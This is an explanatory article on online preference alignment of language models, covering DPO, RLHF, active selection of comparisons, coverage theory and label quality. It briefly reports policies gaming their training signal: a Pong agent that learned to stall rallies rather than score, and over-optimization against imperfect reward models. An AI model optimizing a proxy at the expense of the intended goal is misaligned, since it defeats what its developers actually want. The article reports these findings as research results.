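# Online alignment of language models with small, selected batches of preference data

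## What is online preference alignment, and what counts as a small curated batch?

Online preference alignment adjusts a language model's behaviour using comparisons between its own answers, collected during training. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a training step makes similar answers more likely. The updated model then produces the next answers to be compared. More often, developers first collect a large dataset of comparisons and then train on it without asking for further judgements. Asking for judgements during training lets them choose each comparison based on what the model has already learned, so they may need fewer. Because human judgements are expensive, most experiments on the method use a simulated labeller, which is another model that judges the answers instead of a person.

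### From demonstrations to rewards

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text of every kind, so a good answer to a question is only one of many continuations it might produce. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good written responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the resulting model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

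Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that expert demonstrations are laborious to write and that comparisons are often easier to collect. So the policy generates two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. Each judgement is a preference label, and a method's label budget is the number of labels it may collect.

A label records which response won and nothing about the margin. To get from many labels to a score, developers fit a reward model, commonly a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

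$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first response has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. The difference $\Delta$ is then 1, $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and the first response has a 1/1.37, or 73%, chance of being preferred. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between the rewards affects the probability. Under this model, an ordinary labeller will pick the lower-scoring response the other 27% of the time. Simulated labellers can reproduce this randomness. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compute the probability with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, then draw the choice at random with that probability.

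Fitting the reward model means raising the probability that the formula gives to the labellers' choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one.

The final stage gives the whole pipeline its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective has a brake built in:

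$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. It is less clear how strong the penalty needs to be. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set their coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be entirely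 unnecessary at that size.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Its starting point is that the penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, which makes the solution hard to use directly. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry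 formula needs only the difference between their rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of that fraction, times $\beta$, serves as the response's reward. The preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward is the margin by which the policy ranks the preferred response higher. The function $\sigma$ converts this margin into a predicted probability that the labeller would choose as they did, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

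At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both fractions equal one and the predicted probability is 50% for every pair. Reaching the 73% of the earlier example takes a margin of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response's fraction must then be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the rejected one's, whereas with $\beta=1$ it need only be about 2.7 times as large. Small changes in token probabilities can produce even the larger factor, because the probability of a long response is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model to fit a label. The loss contains no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

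A training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ranking is. A pair gets a weight of 0.27 if the policy assigns the correct ranking a probability of 73%, and 0.73 if it assigns only 27%. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### Offline, periodic and online

In their offline recipe, the reference model generates responses and people label them before the policy starts to change. In practice, developers often skip the generation step and reuse a public dataset. However, the loss does not require offline data. Both responses in a pair can instead come from the current policy during training, which makes them on-policy responses.

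Asghari and colleagues compare offline, periodic and online versions of alignment that use similar update rules. In the offline version, the initial policy generates all the responses, the reward model learns from the complete set of labels, and the policy then trains against that reward model. The periodic version stops after every 400 batches of 64 labels, or 25,600 labels, to train a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting points on all the data collected so far. The new policy then generates the next 400 batches. In the online version, the policy generates a single batch, and both the reward model and the policy take a small step before the next one. Over 200,000 prompts, the periodic schedule would produce about eight policies and the online schedule more than 3,000. Shorter periods improve the periodic version but require more full training runs, and incremental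 updates avoid this retraining.

When training runs for thousands of steps, researchers must decide what to use as the reference model. Asghari and colleagues use a slowly moving copy of the policy, which they call an anchor. After each update, they blend a little of the new policy's parameters into a running average, and the KL term pulls the policy towards that average. This restrains sudden movement but still allows the policy to drift far from its starting point in small steps. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, instead keep the fine-tuned starting model as a fixed reference throughout.

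Papers use the term "online" loosely. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses "iterated" and "online" RLHF interchangeably, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) combines them as "online iterative RLHF". Both papers are describing repeated rounds of data collection and retraining, for which "periodic" is a better term. A paper with "online" in its title may therefore report anything from a handful of large rounds to an update after every few dozen labels.

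Generating fresh responses is also different from selecting which ones to label. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies earlier methods by whether the policy learns as it interacts and whether the algorithm actively picks what to ask about, and finds that most fall short on at least one. Plain online DPO sends two responses from the current policy for labelling, with no selection. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes searching a stored dataset for informative comparisons, with no new behaviour from the policy. If an experiment introduces both fresh responses and active selection at once, its results cannot show which of them helped.

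### One round, and four quantities to keep apart

The online DPO algorithm given by Oh and colleagues illustrates a single round. It draws a batch of prompts from a pool, and the current policy generates several candidate responses to each. A selection rule then picks one or more pairs of candidates for labelling; the simplest rule picks at random. A judge marks the better response in each pair, and the algorithm uses the DPO loss to update the policy on the resulting triples of prompt, winner and loser. The next round begins with the updated policy. Random and active versions of the method differ only at the selection step.

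Such a round involves prompts, generated responses, labels and training steps, and their numbers can differ widely. Asghari and colleagues, for example, use batches of 64 prompts with 16 responses each, so the policy writes 1,024 responses per batch. The 16 responses to each prompt can form 120 pairs, which gives 7,680 possible comparisons across the batch. The labeller sees one pair per prompt and returns 64 labels.

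Their online algorithm then trains the policy on more than the labelled pairs. For each of the 64 prompts, the policy learns from the labelled pair and from the pair of responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. The policy then generates 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, and the reward model alone ranks them. One round uses 128 prompts, 2,048 responses and two policy updates, but still only 64 labels.

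The number of labeled pairs also differs from the number of pairs processed in training in the experiments of Oh and colleagues. They use 10,000 preference pairs in each setting and train for 625 steps of 64 pairs. This amounts to 40,000 uses of a pair, which agrees with their setting of four updates per sample. Multiplying steps by batch size would therefore overstate the label budget fourfold. When a method claims to be efficient, one has to ask which resource it saves. Generating 16 candidates to find one good question, for example, reduces the human attention needed but uses more computing time.

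### What "curated" and "small" can mean

In online alignment, an algorithm rather than a person usually curates the data, and it can do so at several points. It can select prompts. The active method that Oh and colleagues test starts by keeping the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. It can also select pairs of responses. Asghari and colleagues choose, from 120 possible pairs, the one for which their reward model has the most uncertainty that a label could resolve.

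The algorithm may also choose whether to request a label at all. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) generates 20 responses to each prompt and scores them with an ensemble of reward models, trained separately so that their disagreement shows where the scores are unreliable. Prompts on which the models disagree go to the outside labeller, which is itself a reward model in the paper's experiments. The ensemble labels most of the others, and only queries to the outside labeller count against the budget. The algorithm also discards pairs with a predicted preference close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%, so the pair with rewards of 2 and 1 would narrowly be kept.

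The last stage at which data can be curated is after the judgement, by reviewing the labels. Bai and colleagues let their workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response and kept only comparisons above the weakest grade. Discarding labels may improve the data, but they have already been paid for, whereas prompts and pairs can be selected before that money is spent.

How freely an algorithm can choose which responses to show depends on who judges them. Liu and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from the live users of a product. The algorithm can show annotators two poor responses if the comparison is informative. Users want good answers, so the system has to balance what it might learn from each response against the quality of that response.

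No fixed threshold makes a batch small. "Small" can describe the number of labels gathered between two updates or the entire budget, and a method that gathers 64 labels at a time can still use 20,000 in total. Whether a total counts as small depends on the method it is compared with. Singhal and colleagues run their tests over a range of about 30,000 outside labels, three times the 10,000 pairs that Oh and colleagues use, and both groups present their work as learning under a limited budget. Asghari and colleagues can call fewer than 20,000 labels a large saving because their offline version needed 200,000 to do as well, with the same simulator supplying the labels and judging the result. Comparison with a weak baseline makes a method's savings look larger.

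### Origins

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) already combined fresh comparisons with selected ones, though for simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. While a policy trained in the game or simulator, contractors compared pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from their choices. To select the pairs, the algorithm drew ten times as many candidates as it would show to people and kept those on which the predictions of three reward models varied most. In the robot tasks, training with about 700 human labels nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 labels, were more mixed. Labeling and computing costs were already close, at an estimated $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage and $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

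They also tested the method with parts removed or changed, using each task's true reward both to generate labels and to score performance. Collecting every label at the start of training did badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Choosing pairs by disagreement was less clearly useful. In some tasks it did worse than choosing at random, and they called their selection rule a crude approximation. Researchers still use the idea, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists selecting comparisons for annotation among the current uses of reward-model ensembles.

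Bai and colleagues at Anthropic regularly collected new preference data for a language assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with it and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with the first model and 52,000 with a version that generated several responses, most often 16, and used a reward model to pick among them. The team then gave the workers newly trained models roughly every week for about five weeks and gathered another 22,000 comparisons, about 4,400 a week. They noted that their use of "online" was unconventional, because each round trained a new model on the combined data instead of continuing to train the old one. They dropped the weakest preferences but did not use any measure of uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label.

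Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the first model, and the other took about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three collections. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. People both labelled the training data and judged the resulting policies, which is rare in this literature. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds, and another third came from the sampled-and-ranked responses, so the result is stronger evidence for using comparisons from improved models in general than for weekly retraining in particular.

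## Why can fresh comparisons teach more than a large stored dataset?

A stored preference dataset holds judgements of responses written before training began, some by an earlier version of the policy and others by different models. As training changes the policy, its new responses differ from the ones people judged, a mismatch called distribution shift. Fresh comparisons reduce this mismatch because both responses come from the current policy. They helped in most experiments from 2024 and 2025. However, in nearly all the experiments, a model rather than a person scored the fresh responses, and in the 2024 experiments that model had usually been trained on the same stored labels.

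### A three-response example

In a simplified example, a prompt has only three possible responses: a full answer, a brief answer and a rambling one. The reference model gives the full and brief answers about half the time each and rambles once in a million. Developers sample pairs from it and ask labellers to compare them. The rambling answer would appear in about one pair in 500,000, so even a dataset of 200,000 pairs would probably not contain it. Labellers prefer the full answer to the brief one 73% of the time, which again corresponds to a reward difference of 1.

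The DPO loss on these pairs depends only on how far the policy has raised the full answer relative to the brief one. With $\beta=1$, two very different policies fit the labels equally well:

| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 73% | 7.3% |
| Brief | 50% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Rambling | 0.0001% | almost 0% | 90% |

Under both policies, the full answer is 2.7 times as likely as the brief one, and the average loss is 0.58 per pair. A million more comparisons of full and brief answers would not distinguish the policies, even though Policy 2 produces a rambling answer nine times out of ten.

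The outcome of a real training run depends on how the network generalizes. A language model does not store a separate probability for each response, so an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others with similar wording or style. In practice, this can shift probability to responses outside the dataset. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model offline on pairs labelled by a reward model. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, so the probability of responses outside the dataset must have risen. Those responses may be better or worse than the stored ones.

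Online training would reveal Policy 2's rambling early. Once rambling answers make up 1% of the current policy's output, a batch of 64 pairs sampled from it contains about one rambling answer. If they made up 90%, about 12 of the 64 pairs would compare a rambling answer with a better one, and each of those labels would tend to make rambling less likely.

### Coverage and what offline training can guarantee

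Coverage measures how well the stored responses represent those that a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the stored responses came from the reference model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a single number $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

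In the example, $C$ is a million, because some policy could ramble every time. Under this condition, Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best achievable policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the policy's implied rewards on responses like the stored ones. They measure the shortfall on the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty. A small error on the stored data can therefore become a large one in use, and $C$ limits how much larger.

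The guarantee disappears without global coverage. Suppose the reference model never rambles, and the policy's implied rewards for the full and brief answers are both 0.01 too low. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities of those two answers then add up to 99%, and the remaining 1% goes to rambling. Any probability on a response that the reference model never gives makes the KL divergence infinite, so the policy is infinitely bad on the objective even though it fits the data almost perfectly. Real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so a finite $C$ always exists, but for responses hundreds of tokens long $C$ is so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

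RLHF with a reward model needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The method can stay within that region because it samples from the policy during training and computes the KL penalty on those samples. In the example, Policy 1 has a KL divergence of 0.11 and Policy 2 has one of about 12, so Policy 2 would immediately receive a much larger penalty.

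The advantage has limits. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 could still ramble 9.5% of the time, about 95,000 times as often as the reference policy, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio can be very large even when the divergence is modest. Their proof also assumes that the reward model's scores stay within fixed bounds, but makes no matching assumption about DPO's implied rewards. They defend this by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize reward-model scores.

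The RLHF method in this proof collects no new labels. It fits its reward model to the stored comparisons and uses fresh responses only to apply the penalty. Song and colleagues built a practical version, HyPO, which runs ordinary DPO on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on the policy's own unlabelled responses. On a summarization dataset with human labels, HyPO raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%, as judged by GPT-4, and cut the KL divergence from 45 to 27. So some of the benefit of fresh responses in online training requires computing time but no new labels. HyPO's win rates remained below published results for full RLHF.

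Offline training can also succeed on responses it has never seen, as long as they share features with the stored ones. Suppose the brief answer lies exactly halfway between two others in the features that determine reward. If labellers prefer it to one of them, a model that has learned the right features will infer that the other is better still. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses, 16 shared features and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. Without the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of quality.

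### Testing the explanations

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches under controlled conditions. They used four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human raters. They used it to relabel the stored pairs and to judge the final policies.

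The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a preference model of the same size first trained on those pairs, then labelled new ones during training. It labelled 32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps, or about 128,000 in total. These labels contained no new information from the simulated raters, which makes any online advantage surprising. Both policies trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that moves the margin between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target.

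Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Win rates rose with divergence and then fell. The fall is over-optimization, in which a policy keeps improving on an imperfect training signal while its real quality declines. The online policies generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain the online advantage, because the team tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training.

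Online training may work better simply because it exposes the policy to a greater variety of responses. To test this, researchers saved every pair from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs were shuffled, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond a certain point. The policy therefore had to train on the right responses at roughly the right time.

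Better responses did not close the gap either. The team generated both responses in each pair with the finished online policy and had the large model label the pairs. A new policy trained on these pairs ended up only slightly better than its starting point, although the responses came from a far stronger policy. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, which makes the dataset on-policy early in training.

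A more accurate judge does not seem to explain the online method's advantage. The small preference models classified pairs more accurately than the offline policies did, but a policy's accuracy at this task did not predict how well it wrote. On the stored pairs, offline policies picked the winner 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies produced better responses. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline policies but did not close it.

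Results were more mixed when Tang and colleagues trained only on the winning response of each pair. Online training still led on two datasets but not on Chatbot Arena, and shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Greater variety is therefore a reasonable explanation for that loss, and their rejection of it applies mainly to losses that also lower the probability of the rejected response.

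Song and colleagues explain the gap by coverage and Tang and colleagues reject coverage as the explanation, but their findings are compatible because they use the word differently. In the shuffling experiment, coverage means whether the dataset contains the same responses, whereas in the theory it means how likely each response is in the data compared with under a given policy. A shuffled dataset can therefore contain every useful pair and still offer few that matter to the policy at a particular step. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) extends the theory for a simplified class of policies. With a fixed dataset, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. With on-policy DPO, each update improves the coverage of the next batch, and the error can shrink much faster, even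 without a special rule for exploring.

### When fresh responses matter most

Tajwar and colleagues studied when on-policy responses help. In one set of experiments, the true reward depended only on the length of the response, so they could measure it exactly. They trained a reward model on preference pairs and optimized the policy against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They varied how often the policy generated new responses.

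More frequent sampling gave faster progress and better results when the shortest responses were best, and therefore rare under the starting model, but made almost no difference when responses of average length were best. The benefit was greatest when the team also shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the starting model's output. In the same experiments with DPO, the online version clearly beat the offline version when good responses were rare and matched it when they were common.

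Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference data to resemble the harder case more often, because labellers tend to favour longer responses than models usually give. In a more realistic test with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, frequent sampling again led to higher reward. The same reward model labelled the original pairs and scored the outcome.

### How fresh do the responses have to be?

Updating the policy after every batch is awkward because generation has to wait for training, and training has to wait for labels. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much delay is acceptable. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model generating responses received the latest parameters. A program checked the answers to maths problems. For ordinary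 user requests, a public reward model supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the results on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

| Updates between refreshes | Maths accuracy (Math500) | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
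| 5 | not reported | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |

These results confirm the online advantage on a newer and larger model than most of those in the 2024 experiments, and on a task with objectively correct answers. They also show that training can tolerate slightly out-of-date responses, much as Tang and colleagues found with light shuffling. On Arena-Hard, refreshing the responses every ten updates looked worse than full online training with GPT-4o as the judge, but the two scored within two points of each other with an older GPT-4 model as the judge.

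The rounds in this experiment were short. The chat runs used about 31 prompts per step, so ten steps produced roughly 310 pairs. By contrast, Asghari and colleagues retrain their periodic version only after every 25,600 labels (see the later section on their comparison). Lanchantin and colleagues therefore give no reason to expect that a few very large rounds would match online training.

Short rounds would suit human labellers, who could label a few hundred pairs at a time instead of labelling while training is paused. Short rounds would not reduce the number of labels, which this experiment did not try to limit. The reward model tended to score longer responses higher, and responses grew longer during online training on chat. The team accounted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep, and AlpacaEval also corrects for it, but no people judged the results.

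### Combining stored and new labels

A team that already has a preference dataset can still use it when training online. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes HPO, a method that uses stored labels to reduce the number of new labels needed. Unlike the similarly named HyPO, HPO collects fresh labels.

In each round, the current policy gives one response to a prompt and a sampling policy, built from earlier versions, gives another. A labeller compares them, and the pair is added to an online collection. The algorithm then draws $\gamma$ pairs at random from the stored dataset and applies the DPO loss to the old and new pairs together. An extra term lowers the probability of responses typical of the sampling policy, which pushes the next policy toward different responses. With $\gamma=0$, the method ignores the stored data. If $\gamma$ is too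 large, the stored data dominates and the policy explores too little.

The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards have a known upper limit, and the network can represent the optimal policy. It also assumes that every policy under consideration keeps the probability of each response within a fixed factor of the reference model's. This last assumption already implies global coverage by the reference model, so HPO relaxes only the requirement on the stored dataset, which need not contain any response that the optimal policy would give.

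The saving is easiest to see when reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as length, politeness and accuracy. Stored pairs that differ in length help to determine the weight on length, even if both responses are poor. Let $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ be the number of independent directions among these features about which the stored pairs give too little information. After $T$ new labels, and with $\gamma$ in proportion to $T$, HPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order

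$$R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot d_{\mathrm{hyb}}}{T}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Bose and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no purely offline or purely online method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ with $T$ labels. The number of new labels needed for a given quality therefore grows with $d\cdot d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ instead of $d^2$. With 100 features, of which the stored data leaves 20 directions open, that is a fifth as many. If the stored data says nothing useful, $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ equals $d$ and the saving disappears.

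The formula describes how the need for labels grows, but a team can't use it to calculate how many to collect. For a maximum reward of 5, the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ alone is about 22,000, and the limits for the purely offline and online methods contain no such factor. The experiment was also far from practice, with no language model or people, only 500 artificial responses with 100 features and a known reward function. Bose and colleagues gave HPO 500 stored pairs, on which offline methods did poorly, and counted those pairs in its total. HPO still came closer to the optimum than online methods that used the same total number of labels, all of them new. For example, they compared HPO with 250 new labels to online methods with 750.

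### When a stored dataset is the better choice

The simplest reason to prefer stored data is price. Public datasets cost almost nothing, whereas fresh labels require a labelling service that keeps up with training. If online training needs a tenth as many labels, it reduces labelling costs only when a fresh label costs less than ten times as much as a stored one. Generating new responses also adds computing costs.

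Stored data also works well when it already covers the responses that matter. Experiments by Tajwar and colleagues suggest a rough check for this, sampling from the starting model and seeing how often labellers would rate its responses highly. If good responses are common, training mainly has to make them more frequent, and fresh sampling adds little. Chatbot Arena results from Tang and colleagues show that a real dataset can come close to this situation, at least with some loss functions.

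A dataset can even contain good responses that on-policy sampling would almost never produce, such as answers from a stronger model. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model offline on pairs that often compared responses from models of different strength, and the probability of the preferred responses rose. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, however, pairs from a much stronger policy were of little use to a small model. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that it helps if the two responses in a pair differ clearly and the model is large enough to learn the difference. But a clear difference is not always enough. Tang and colleagues also paired responses from an early version of the online policy with responses from the finished one, and these pairs worked no better than pairs from the finished policy alone. They suggest that the model may fail to learn from such a contrast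 when both responses are too far from what it would write itself.

Some teams cannot collect labels during training, for instance because only a few specialists can judge the answers. They can still sample fresh responses and score them with a reward model trained on the stored labels, as most of the 2024 experiments did. That reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. Tang and colleagues measured this decline against their simulated raters and consider it a partial cause of over-optimization. These teams have to stop training while the reward model is still accurate, and they need at least a few new labels from the specialists to check that it is.

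## What makes a preference comparison good to train on?

A preference comparison is worth training on if the label is right and the two responses differ in a way the model can learn from. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that, for DPO, the gap in quality between the responses matters more than how good the better one is. In one of them, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected for a large gap improved a model more than 60,000 random pairs. However, the advantage was less certain for reward models, and the largest DPO gain in that experiment came from a method that used no preference labels. Language models did almost all the labelling in this research.

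### Five meanings of quality

Researchers can mean at least five things by "high-quality" preference data. Suppose a prompt has a full answer with a reward of 2, a brief one with a reward of 1 and a rambling one with a reward of −3. A label is correct if it picks the response with the higher reward. The preferred response is good if the full answer wins, but only adequate if the brief answer beats the rambling one. The gap is the difference in reward, which is 1 between the full and brief answers and 5 between the full and rambling ones. Difficulty depends on who ranks the pair, since an expert may find a pair easy that the current policy gets wrong. Variety is a property of the whole set, and even a thousand comparisons with large gaps would teach a model little about poetry if they were all about tax law.

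Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer the full answer to the brief one 73% of the time and to the rambling one 99% of the time. Choosing pairs with wide gaps therefore produces more correct labels from the same labellers. But if almost everyone would choose the same response, the label reveals little about what people want. Such an obvious comparison can still be good for training the policy, and better than one that would settle an open question about people's preferences.

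The idea that a small, careful selection might be enough owes much to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. However, these examples were demonstrations, not preferences.

### How often are labels right?

People often disagree about which response is better. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found agreement of only about 63% between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers.

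Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. If every pair has one right answer, and two labellers each find it with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Accuracy of 75% gives 63% agreement, and 84% gives 73%. This estimate counts every disagreement as a mistake, although some are differences of taste.

Language models are not clearly more reliable labellers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared its simulated labeller with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored, and the two agreed on 77% of pairs. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models can share a bias.

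Asking several people about the same pair can reduce wrong labels. If each labeller is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, but the two extra labels could have gone to two other pairs. With a budget of 3,000 labels, a team can label 3,000 pairs once and expect 2,250 right labels and 750 wrong ones, or label 1,000 pairs three times and expect 844 right and 156 wrong. Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO training, so a wrong label cancels roughly one right label on a similar pair. After this cancellation, labelling each pair once leaves 1,500 right labels, compared with 688 for labelling each pair three times, and it covers three times as many pairs.

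Asking a third labeller only when the first two disagree gives the same 84% with an average of 2.4 labels per pair. The budget then covers about 1,260 pairs, with a surplus of about 870. Spreading the labels across more pairs is still better by this simple count. Repeating labels makes more sense when suitable pairs are scarce, or when the labels form a test set and each error distorts the measurement. Repetition does little to correct a bias the labellers share, such as a tendency to favour the longer answer.

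### Why errors matter more in a small set

In a large dataset, many other comparisons usually counteract a wrong label. Suppose each comparison on some topic has a 25% chance of a wrong label. The chance that at least half the labels are wrong is below one in a thousand with 40 comparisons, but 26% with four.

The DPO weighting makes wrong labels more harmful as training goes on. If the policy already gives the right ranking a probability of 90%, a correct label gets a weight of 0.10 and a wrong one a weight of 0.90, so one wrong label has as much weight as nine correct ones. Training on each pair several times, which is common when labels are scarce, repeats the effect.

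A small set of comparisons may also come from too few people to reflect how preferences differ. If one person in five prefers brief answers, a group of five randomly chosen labellers has a 33% chance of including none of them. Majority voting reduces the minority's influence further. When three randomly chosen people vote between a brief and a full answer, the brief answer wins only 10% of the time, although 20% of people prefer it.

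People also make different trade-offs between the same qualities. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who accepts less clarity for enough extra accuracy. Its method scores responses on such qualities with inexpensive automatic checks and records the score differences between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the user once gave up 0.1 points of clarity for 0.3 points of accuracy. Under the method's assumptions, they would also give up 0.2 points for 0.6, so the method doesn't need to ask about a pair with those differences. A reward model could still be very uncertain about that pair, and an algorithm that relied on this uncertainty would request an unnecessary label.

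### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues propose that a policy often does not need preferred responses that are better than its own. According to their delta learning hypothesis, it can improve by training on two responses that are both worse than what it would write, as long as one is better than the other in some informative way.

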